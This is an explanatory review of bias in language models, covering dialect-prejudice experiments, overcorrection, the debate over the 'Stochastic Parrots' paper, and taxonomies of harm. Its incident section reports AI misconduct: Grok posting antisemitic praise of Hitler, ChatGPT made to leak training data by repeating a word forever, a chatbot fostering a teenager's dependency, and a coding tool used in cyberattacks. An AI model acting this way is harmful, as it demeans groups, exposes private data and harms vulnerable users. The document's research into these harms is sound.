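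Even random picking can lose rare material. If one sentence in a million uses a certain expression, a model that writes a million sentences has a 37% chance of never using it, and a model trained only on that text can't learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of loss "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output, and after several generations the text had deteriorated badly. Keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that new text is normally added to the old text instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they proved that the error then never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.6, times its original size.

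The web does accumulate text in this way, so a runaway loop is unlikely. But the error, though limited, does not return to its starting level, as the last column of the table shows. Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, and whether this adds to a bias depends on what they generate and keep. Models increasingly help with these choices. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models choosing between descriptions of comparable items picked the one written by a model more often than people did. If models filter training text with the same preference, synthetic text will make up more of what remains.

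Each step of the loop therefore has some support, mostly from small or artificial experiments. The loop's strength outside the laboratory is much harder to estimate, because researchers rarely know which web pages a model generated, who read them, or which ones a developer later used for training.

### What post-training removes

Gehman's study tested base models, which few people now use directly. Post-training clearly removes some of the bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced text that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

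Gehman and colleagues had already found that blocking words reduces toxic text far less than further training on clean text does. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text only from 48% to 43%. Bender and colleagues give a reason to expect this when they describe bias as a continuum, from slurs to phrases like "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, or "tantrum" for a woman's account of sexism. A word list can't catch the subtler cases, and human raters can catch them only if they notice the bias.

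#### Dialect

The best-known test of what raters miss is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English version of each. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective *x*, the score was the average over all pairs of

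ln [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English) ]

For example, if "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair would contribute ln 2, or about 0.69. The prompts never mentioned race. Real speakers of the two dialects also differ in what they talk about, so the researchers compared unpaired tweets as well and got similar results.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took the adjectives from a series of studies that had asked Americans about racial stereotypes since 1933. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than the views of African Americans that participants had expressed in any of those studies. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, most of the models were more positive than the participants had ever been. GPT-4's strongest associations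 were all favourable when African Americans were named and all unfavourable when the prompt used the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also had models judge imaginary defendants, with a tweet as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of those who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a version where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. The set-up is a sound test for hidden associations, because the two versions of a paired tweet mean the same thing. But courts don't decide cases this way, and the results don't show whether such gaps predict harm in realistic use.

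The researchers compared GPT-3 with the post-trained GPT-3.5 to find out what human feedback had changed. They rated the most strongly associated adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Associations with | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, and the second is too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface but leaves it intact underneath. Their results support this for one pair of models, which also differed in other ways. The gap between overt and covert associations grew because the overt ones improved, so the results don't show that feedback made the covert prejudice worse.

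Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to what developers look for. Filters and raters remove open racism because people recognise it, but the usual sets of rated answers contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Post-training may even make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study of reward models, which learn to predict raters' preferences and then score a model's answers during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often scored it lower than standard English.

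#### Word associations and choices between people

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people had done something, for example, it said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. They gave a model two names or groups and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the two next to each word. With the names Julia and Ben, and words about weddings and offices, the score was

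share of Julia's words that are about weddings + share of Ben's words that are about offices − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. In one example, GPT-4 sorted school subjects between "girl" and "boy", and assigned five of the seven humanities to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy". The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When the choice was between "black" and "white", it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

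Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight post-trained models. The sorting task exaggerates the problem, because the model has to put every word with one group or the other and can't answer "neither". "Black" also has gloomy associations as a colour, unrelated to people, and the bias was smaller when the researchers used African names instead.

The 2024 preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* includes a second test that is more informative than its word test. Models invented two people, then decided which of them should get which role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. It also picked Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. The bias was weaker than in the word test but still present for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and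 models refused to answer only about 20% of the time. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged people one at a time.

A model can describe its own bias when asked. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when someone asked ChatGPT how its word associations might be wrong, it immediately pointed out the stereotypes. An employer who uses a model to rank people would get such a warning only if they knew to ask for it.

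#### Results from 2026

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused Hofmann's 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three post-trained models. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the African American English versions worse. The gap grew when a model saw both tweets in a pair together, though this increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the three models. This fits what Bai and colleagues found about comparisons, and it matters when models rank candidates, because ranking involves comparing them.

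The gap widened further when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann's finding that models respond more favorably when the topic is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have trained models not to disparage African Americans, and may never have thought of doing the same for "African American English". If so, both results would have the same explanation, that post-training removes only the prejudices developers thought to check for.

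Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, support this reading. Every model they tested linked speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives and made decisions that reflected those associations, and naming the dialect made the bias stronger. Bavarians are not a racial minority, so a dialect's low prestige seems to be enough to produce bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) asks whether prestige or race causes the prejudice, and the answer may well be both. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general dislike of dialects could not fully explain their results, partly because Appalachian English, spoken mostly by white people, did not have the same effect.

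Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training a model to give each African American English tweet the same scores as its standard English counterpart. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets singly, but not reliably when it compared them. Training can therefore reduce the bias, although one round did not generalise even to a slightly different version of the same task.

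The results are from 2026, but the models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024. The study shows that developers' routine post-training had still not dealt with dialect bias more than a year after the release of GPT-4, but it does not measure bias in assistants released this year.

The effect of post-training can also depend on the instructions a model receives later. In *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) told four chatbots to adopt various personas from a set of 162 and found that the amount of offensive or stereotyped output varied with the persona. A company that gives its chatbot a personality may therefore undo some of the effect of post-training without knowing it.

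### When the correction goes too far

Post-training can also overcorrect for bias. Bai and colleagues found that models favoured gay candidates, the reverse of the stereotype the researchers were testing for. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and changed only the person's age, gender and race. The model was more likely to decide in favour of women and of people who were not white, and less likely to decide in favour of older people. The effects were larger when the description stated the person's race and gender than when a name suggested them. Reminding the model that discrimination is illegal reduced the effects considerably.

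In the most public example, in February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War and got images that included Black and Asian people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

Overcorrection and hidden prejudice can exist in the same model because different cues trigger them. A model might favour an applicant described as Black on the form and mark down another whose cover letter contains African American English. The two effects could nearly cancel out in an average, and a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the model was fair.

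### Whether a model should mirror its training text

These criticisms assume that people can agree on what a correct model would do, and Goldberg also objected that Bender and colleagues take this for granted. In his view, they want models to reflect the world as they think it should be, but it is just as reasonable to want a model to reflect language as people use it. He called their position North American and left-leaning, and said they should have presented it as one side of a debate.

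Goldberg gave several reasons for wanting a model that reflects language as people use it. A system that has never seen a slur can't recognise one, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians and sociologists might train a model on old texts to study the prejudices in them. Novelists and rappers use offensive words, and a model that helps to write fiction may need them too. Goldberg accepted that many products should not produce such language, but thought that developers should usually prevent it in the product rather than in the language model.

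In one of several comments on Goldberg's page, DeNeutoy argued that the passages about harm describe what may follow if someone publishes a model's output or uses the model to classify people, and don't say that no model may contain a slur. Goldberg added a note accepting that one could read the paper this way, and said that he would then have little quarrel with it. The reply works for the historian, whose prejudiced model harms nobody. It works less well for the paper's recommendation that developers seek out underrepresented communities when they choose training text, because that advice applies whatever the model's use.

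The charge that Bender and colleagues hide their politics is weaker, because they write that building a definition of, say, sexual harassment into software is "necessarily political", even if the developer keeps to the status quo. But they do not discuss the case for a model that keeps the biases of its sources.

Other replies questioned whether web text shows how people use language. DeNeutoy cited a remark by Bender that web text is not a natural sample, and the unequal way it is selected supports this. A commenter called MadamePratolungo accused Goldberg of treating the part of the internet that developers can scrape as if it were the world. Goldberg answered that he had never claimed the data mirrors the world. He meant that a model trained on Reddit should reflect how people write on Reddit. She replied with the example of GPT-3 linking Muslims with violence. About two billion people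 are Muslim, nearly all of them peaceful, and they wrote little of the text from which the model learned about them.

Goldberg's position is consistent, but his objection justifies keeping biases only for some uses. Somebody who wants to study Reddit has a good reason to want Reddit's biases, but most people use language models for tasks more like summarizing a job application, where they have no such reason. Developers also can't avoid the choice by leaving the data alone, since training on Reddit is already a choice about whose language to reproduce.

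Developers cannot remove every bias from a language model. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a 2025 review, points out that language models work by learning which words occur together more often than others. The associations of "nurse" with "hospital" and with "she" are both uneven patterns of this kind. People have to decide which of these patterns a given product should ignore, and Goldberg was right that they will disagree about some of those decisions.

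The two sides agree only that amplification is a problem. A model that turns 70% into 84% misrepresents its training text and treats women unfairly. In his replies, Goldberg conceded that models probably exaggerate what is common and neglect what is rare, and called this a fault "that should be fixed".

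## The harms the paper lists

A model's skewed probabilities can harm people only when its output reaches someone or affects a decision. Bender and colleagues list how this might happen and who would be harmed. Some of their terms come from a distinction other researchers drew four years earlier.

### Allocative and representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach made the distinction in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, explained it to a larger audience in a keynote speech that December. Gizmodo reported on the speech in *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*.

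A system causes allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or resource from people because of their group. Crawford's example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A system causes representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, whether or not a resource is at stake. In 2015, for instance, Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas". Most people would say this did harm, even though nobody was refused a loan as a result.

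The two kinds of harm also differ in who suffers them. A bank's records would show which women it turned down. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that representational harm affects the standing of a whole group, and therefore all its members, rather than specific individuals. It can occur without a mistake. Some programs that describe photographs tend to tag men with their professions and women with their appearance. Each tag may be accurate, but together they present women in terms of how they look.

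Some cases involve both kinds of harm. Crawford used an example from *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), for which Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google ads. A company that sells public records had paid for ads to appear beside people's names. Some ads were neutral ("Looking for Trevon Jones?") and others suggested a criminal past ("Trevon Jones, Arrested?"). On the site that carried more ads, a name typical of Black Americans was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. For names such as DeShawn and Jermaine, 81% to 86% of searches on one site brought up such an ad, compared with 23% to 29% for names such as Jill and Emma.

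The ads had little to do with whether a person had an arrest record. Sweeney's own name brought up the arrest version, although the company had no arrest record for her. The names of three women called Jill brought up neutral ads, although the company's database had arrest records under all three.

Linking Black names with crime is a representational harm. Sweeney also asked readers to imagine competing for a job when such an ad appears beside their name but not beside their rivals'. If the ad put off an employer, the harm would also be allocative. She measured ads, not hiring decisions, so her study demonstrates the representational harm but only makes the allocative harm plausible. She noted that American employment law would offer little help, since an applicant would need to have an arrest record and prove that the employer had used the ad.

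"Allocative" and "representational" describe effects, and one output can have both. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does from the effects. Asking "Can you pass the salt?" is an act, and the salt's arrival is its effect. Similarly, stereotyping is something a system does, and the harm is its effect. They weaken this useful distinction by saying that an output entrenches a social hierarchy as soon as the system generates it. That seems to imply that a stereotype does harm even if nobody reads it, a claim no experiment could test.

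According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford made a stronger claim in her keynote: biases that cause representational harm lie at the root of all allocative harm. This is often true, but not always. Suppose a bank's software rewards long credit histories, and many women have short ones because their family's accounts were in their husbands' names. The software would refuse more women even if it contained no association between women and unreliability.

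### What researchers meant by "bias"

Barocas and Wallach later co-wrote *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020), which examined whether researchers who studied bias had any such harm in mind. The team read all 146 papers on "bias" in language technology that it knew of. It sorted each paper twice, by the harm given as a reason for the work and by the harm the paper's method could measure or reduce. The table leaves out the study's other categories, and a paper can count in more than one row.

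| Harm | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers with a method that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |

The allocative row shows the largest mismatch. Researchers would mention screening job applications to explain why a skewed word embedding mattered, but then measure only the embedding. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, instead of justifying the work with a distant effect that nobody had measured.

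They also found that most of the papers did not critically examine what counts as "bias". About 16% gave only a vague reason for the work or none, and 32% raised no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a problem of accuracy. Even papers with a clear purpose often did not explain what was harmful, to whom and why.

This vagueness matters in practice because fixing one kind of "racial bias" would leave the others in place. Researchers had used the term for embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words, for software that rates the emotion in a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and for classifiers that rate African American English as more offensive. The first two concern how a system treats names in a text, while the classifiers penalise people for how they write.

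Many papers still define bias narrowly. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 (82%) defined bias only in technical or mathematical terms. According to their abstract, 94 of the 155 appeared in the past five years, after the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, though their introduction gives a different count. Because research on bias also grew quickly in those years, this count doesn't show whether such definitions are becoming less common. About 80% of the papers studied gender, but only 30% studied race or ethnicity and 19% religion. Only 20 of the 189 recommended ways to use their findings in real systems.

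### The list

Bender and colleagues cite the 2020 survey, and their list of harms follows much of its advice. For most of the harms, they state who might be hurt and how.

| Cause | Who is harmed | Kind of harm | Example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's text contains subtle stereotypes | Readers in the stereotyped group, and people whom other readers then treat worse | Psychological harm, stronger stereotypes, lost opportunities | Calling undocumented immigrants "illegals" |
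| A model's text is openly abusive | The same people, and whoever appears to have written the text | The same harms, possibly worse, plus violence and damage to reputation | Racial slurs |
| A biased model is part of a system that classifies text | The people the system makes decisions about | Allocative harm, damage to reputation | None |
| A biased model adds words to a search query | People whom the results demean | Stronger stereotypes, psychological harm | Safiya Noble's research on search engines |
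| Someone uses a model to deceive | People drawn into extremism, and the victims of their violence | Radicalisation, violence | GPT-3 writing as a conspiracy theorist to fill a recruitment board |
| A translation is fluent but wrong | The author of the original text | Wrongful arrest | A Palestinian man's "good morning" |
| A model reveals personal details from its training text | The people whose details they are | Loss of privacy | Researchers extracting such details from a model |

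The paper's most concrete example of harm is a mistranslation. In 2017 a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and the Israeli police arrested him. The police might have doubted the translation if it had been clumsy. Bender and colleagues feared that such errors would be harder to notice with larger models, because a whole passage would read smoothly.

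The listed harms differ in whether anyone intends them and whether they depend on text that seems coherent. An extremist recruiter intends harm, but nobody does in the cases of stereotypes, abuse, classification and search. Recruitment also requires such text, since a recruitment board full of gibberish would convince nobody. However, a classifier can misjudge a person without generating any text, and a leaked phone number can do harm without any surrounding text.

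The distinction between allocative and representational harm fits only part of the list. Leaking a phone number neither withholds a resource from a group nor demeans a group. The arrested man lost his freedom because of a translation error, but the account does not show that the error was more likely for Palestinians. Even the first entry fits awkwardly, because a reader who feels insulted by a stereotype is a specific person, whereas Katzman and colleagues reserve "representational harm" for the effect on a group's standing.

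Bender and colleagues don't call their list a taxonomy, and they don't rate the harms by likelihood or severity. They make only a few comparisons. They say, for example, that the harms of abusive text are "perhaps more acute" when it is violent or defamatory, and that extremists' victims probably suffer more than the recruits. They call the bias in classifiers "especially pernicious" because neither the user nor the person affected can usually see it. A developer who could fix only one problem would get little help from the list in choosing it.

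The listed harms also differ in how many steps separate them from the output. A classifier's misjudgement can affect somebody immediately. A stereotype in a chatbot's answer leads to somebody losing a job only if a reader notices it, believes it, has power over a person in the stereotyped group and acts on the belief. If each of these four steps happened one time in ten, all four would happen once in 10,000 such answers. Bender and colleagues cite research on discrimination for the later steps, but none that traces a single text to a lost opportunity. This resembles the habit that Blodgett and colleagues criticised, although the list also includes the insult to the reader as a harm in itself.

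One of the psychological harms, stereotype threat, now has weaker support than it once seemed to. This is the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group makes them perform worse, for example in an exam. Paulette Flore and colleagues tested it in 2018 on more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school pupils and found no effect on girls' mathematics scores. The idea that demeaning text hurts the people it demeans does not depend on stereotype threat.

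### What has happened in real use

Products in public use have since generated nearly every kind of output the paper lists. Evidence that the output harmed anyone is less common, and it is strongest in cases with an identifiable victim.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI looked for subtle stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers. They resubmitted real ChatGPT requests under different users' names and had another model compare the answers. A difference that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in about one answer in 1,000 on average, and in about one in 100 in the worst case. That is rare for any one user but could affect many people on a service that receives billions of questions a day. The study did not measure how such answers affect readers.

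**Overt abuse.** On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in public replies on X. The company apologised and blamed a change that had been active for 16 hours. The change, which included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. This is only half convincing, because such an instruction produces antisemitism only if the model has learned how antisemites write.

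**Classification.** Many schools use software to detect essays written by AI, and some of it measures how predictable the text is to a language model. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as machine-written, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. People writing in a second language tend to use common words, which makes their text more predictable to a model. Vanderbilt University turned off its detector that August, partly because of this bias. A false accusation can damage a student's reputation and grade, so it fits both of the harms Bender and colleagues predicted for classifiers. The cause is different, though, because the detectors penalise plain English rather than an association with a group.

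**Search.** Noble had found that Google returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". A language model could cause something similar if it linked the phrase to sexual terms and added them to the query. Outsiders can rarely see which words a search engine adds, so this mechanism is difficult to document. Wired reported a related, more visible failure in October 2024, when AI search tools from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity were answering questions about the average IQ of various countries with figures from Richard Lynn. Other scientists have discredited Lynn's work, and white supremacists use it. The tools presented a racist claim as fact, without the surrounding page that might have warned the reader.

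**Deliberate misuse.** In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for racism, and let it post there. It wrote about 15,000 messages in a day, and many users did not realise that a machine had written them. This resembles the scenario in the paper, except that Kilcher did it as a stunt and was not recruiting anyone. Governments and companies have tried something similar for political ends. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none had gained a significantly larger audience by using them. Models have made such text easy to produce in bulk, as Bender and colleagues expected, but these cases don't show that it persuades many people.

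**Mistranslation.** In October 2023, mistranslations on Instagram made some Palestinian users appear to describe themselves as terrorists in their profiles. One profile had contained the word "Palestinian", a flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised. The same year, the news site Rest of World described the case of an Afghan refugee whose asylum application had been translated automatically. The translation changed "I" to "we", so the application contradicted what she had said in an interview, and an American court rejected it. The translation was fluent, and nothing in the English suggested an error.

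**Leaked data.** In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output text from its training data. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 passages, some containing real people's contact details. They told OpenAI before publishing. The experiment showed that a product in use could leak such details, but not that anyone had used them to cause harm.

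Bender and colleagues also briefly mention the risk that people might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge". Their example is advice on avoiding tax. They assumed that users would know the answer wasn't credible but would use it as a clue for further searching. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a man who had blown up a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only public information. As models become more accurate, this risk grows because their answers are more likely to be right, which is the opposite of the reason the paper gives.

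### What the list leaves out

The most surprising omission is the harm to a person who asks an ordinary question and acts on a false answer. In June 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The paper's argument about fluent text applies directly to this harm, but the only innocent misunderstanding it lists concerns translation. Few people used language models to look things up in 2020, which may explain the gap. Bender summarizes the paper more broadly in the slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, where she writes that machines that generate text "can mislead humans".

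The list also omits the people whose work goes into the models. In the 2026 slides, Bender objects to "data theft" and to what she calls ghost work, the human labour that companies present as automation. She mentions 260 physicians who, according to OpenAI, rated 600,000 outputs for its health product, or about 2,300 each. Physicians can probably protect their own interests better than most data labellers, who are often anonymous to the companies that buy their work. The list also leaves out the writers and artists whose work the models learn from, and people who lose work to the models. It omits environmental damage only because the paper covers that separately.

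Emotional reliance on chatbots may be the largest harm missing from the paper's list. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, took his own life after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, arguing that the product had made him dependent on it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show how many of these people are worse off.

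Experiments have only partly answered this question so far. In a study published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. At the end, those who chose to use it longest each day were lonelier, depended on it more, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the reverse.

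The danger was already known in 2020. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a therapist. Bender and colleagues come closest to discussing it in their conclusion. They warn that software that aims to "believably mimic humans" carries a risk of extreme harms, but they don't explain what those harms are.

The two questions that organise the list would not have revealed the harm that can come from growing attached to a chatbot. This harm depends on coherent text, but nobody has to intend it, and the reader does not have to be deceived about where the text comes from. Most people who grow attached to a chatbot know that it is software. The chatbot does not have to express prejudice or say anything false either, since being patient, agreeable and available all night may be enough. The paper mostly describes a stranger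 reading published text, whereas these users spend months in private conversation with a system that responds to what they tell it.

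## Later taxonomies of harm from language models

A few months after the 2021 paper, researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, finished a longer list of harms that includes several missing from the earlier one. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas. The researchers had begun in autumn 2020, at about the same time as Bender and Gebru, so the two lists were developed partly in parallel. A shorter revision, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), came out at FAccT, the conference that had published "Stochastic Parrots".

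### Six areas of risk

| Area (2022 names) | What puts a risk in this area | Example | Observed / anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model repeats unjust or hostile language, or works worse for some groups | Asked what a family is, it describes a married man and woman with children | 4 / 0 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or correctly infers sensitive information | It repeats a private address from its training text | 1 / 1 |
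| Misinformation harms | The model gives a false statement a high probability | A user follows its bad legal advice | 2 / 0 |
| Malicious uses | A person sets out to do harm with the model | A fraudster has it write personalised scam messages | 1 / 3 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | The harm comes from conversation with a system that seems human | A user overestimates a chatbot and relies on it when it is unsafe to do so | 1 / 3 |
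| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Widespread use damages the environment or spreads costs and benefits unfairly | Machine-written text cuts into what authors earn | 1 / 3 |

The last column follows a list of the 2022 paper's risks in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). That list has 20 entries, although the paper itself gives a total of 21.

Weidinger and colleagues call a risk "observed" if researchers already have evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if they don't but consider it likely enough to deserve attention. The evidence for an "observed" risk can include model output that hasn't been shown to harm anyone. For stereotyping, for example, they cite a test in which GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

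They expected the anticipated risks to be observed over time, and some have been. One was that models would help to write code for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few.

Weidinger and colleagues took the example of "woman doctor" and the idea of value lock directly from Bender and colleagues. They use "woman doctor" to explain how ordinary phrases can exclude people. They illustrate value lock with the word "queer", a slur that the people it targeted have reclaimed. A model trained on older text could fail to reflect this change.

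Later taxonomies cover many of the gaps in the 2021 list, including false medical and legal advice, lost income for artists, worse jobs, and misplaced trust in chatbots. They also add surveillance and the inference of private facts that nobody disclosed. According to these taxonomies, better models could make false information more harmful, because a user who gets good answers on one subject may believe bad ones on another.

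But they deliberately left out everything that happens before a model is in use, so they don't cover the people who label training data, whom Bender and colleagues had also omitted. The 2022 version also excludes risks specific to particular applications, such as "chatbots for psychotherapy".

### Sorting harms by their effect on people

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, started from what happens to people rather than what a model does. They read 172 articles and frameworks about harm from algorithms of all kinds, including search engines, speech recognisers and smart devices, and grouped the harms into five types with 20 subtypes.

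Two of the types are the familiar representational and allocative harms. The third is quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for some groups. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Shelby and colleagues divide this harm into the extra work of making oneself understood, the feeling that the product was made for somebody else, and the loss of the product's intended benefits. They quote one person who had changed their speech "just to talk to technology".

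Interpersonal harm covers damage to relations between people and to a person's sense of control, privacy or health. In one example, a woman's car kept malfunctioning after she left a controlling partner, and she then found out that a second person was using the car's app. Social system harm covers effects that build up across a society, such as misinformation, job losses and pollution.

The first three types are much better defined than the others. Shelby and colleagues had between 10 and 14 working labels for each, but had to compress 66 labels into interpersonal harm and 68 into social system harm. They had also searched the literature for "allocative harm" and "representational harm" because those terms already dominated the field, so it is no surprise that these two types are prominent in their results.

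### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were so many lists of risks that Slattery and colleagues, who included researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, catalogued them. They looked for documents that classify the risks of AI in general, excluding any that dealt with a single risk or industry. Their search and inquiries produced 17,288 records. Software trained on their early screening decisions ranked the records by likely relevance, so they could stop after screening 7,945. They kept 43 documents and copied out every risk as originally described.

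They then needed a common set of categories, so they used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers sort some of the material with the most suitable existing scheme and change the scheme wherever something doesn't fit. They started with the 2022 version of Weidinger's taxonomy because it was comprehensive and its authors' papers were among the most cited in the collection.

After sorting 100 risks, they added a seventh domain for failures of AI systems themselves, along with categories for security flaws, competition between developers and failures of governance. After another 100, they reworded the categories to cover AI that does more than write text, and added the welfare of AI systems. After sorting the remaining 577, they separated a system's dangerous abilities from its pursuit of its own goals. They later added a category for risks from interactions among many AI systems.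 The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Weidinger and colleagues treated "exclusionary norms", the category with the "family" and "woman doctor" examples, as a separate risk. This category owed the most to Bender and colleagues and included value lock. Slattery and colleagues first renamed it "misrepresentation and exclusion" and then merged it into "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". None of the 24 current subdomains mentions outdated attitudes.

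The current version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository, the fourth, dates from December 2025 and contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. A risk that 40 documents mention has at least 40 entries, so there are fewer than 1,725 distinct risks. According to the initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the nine newest sources include a classification of 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and another of 135 incidents involving chatbots. Classifications like these are based on incidents, so they are a useful check on lists drawn up in workshops.

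Of the 74 documents, 70% cover some form of discrimination or toxic content:

| Subject | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, all forms | 70% | 14% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| For comparison: misinformation, all forms | 47% | 5% |
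| For comparison: AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |

So discrimination in general is one of the most widely recognised risks of AI, while the narrower problem of a system that works less well for some people is one of the least discussed. These figures measure how much attention each problem gets in lists of AI risks, not how often it occurs.

### One chatbot under three schemes

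Suppose a government agency runs a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a housing benefit, and the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect.

| Scheme | Main category | What else may apply | What an evaluator would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Lower performance for some languages and social groups, under discrimination | Material harm from false information | Whether the same questions get equally accurate answers in both dialects |
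| Shelby and colleagues | Quality-of-service harm | Allocative harm, if people miss out on the benefit | How often people have to rephrase, how many give up, and who ends up with the benefit |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unequal performance across groups, under discrimination and toxicity | False information; lack of robustness | Accuracy in both dialects, plus who or what caused the gap, and when |

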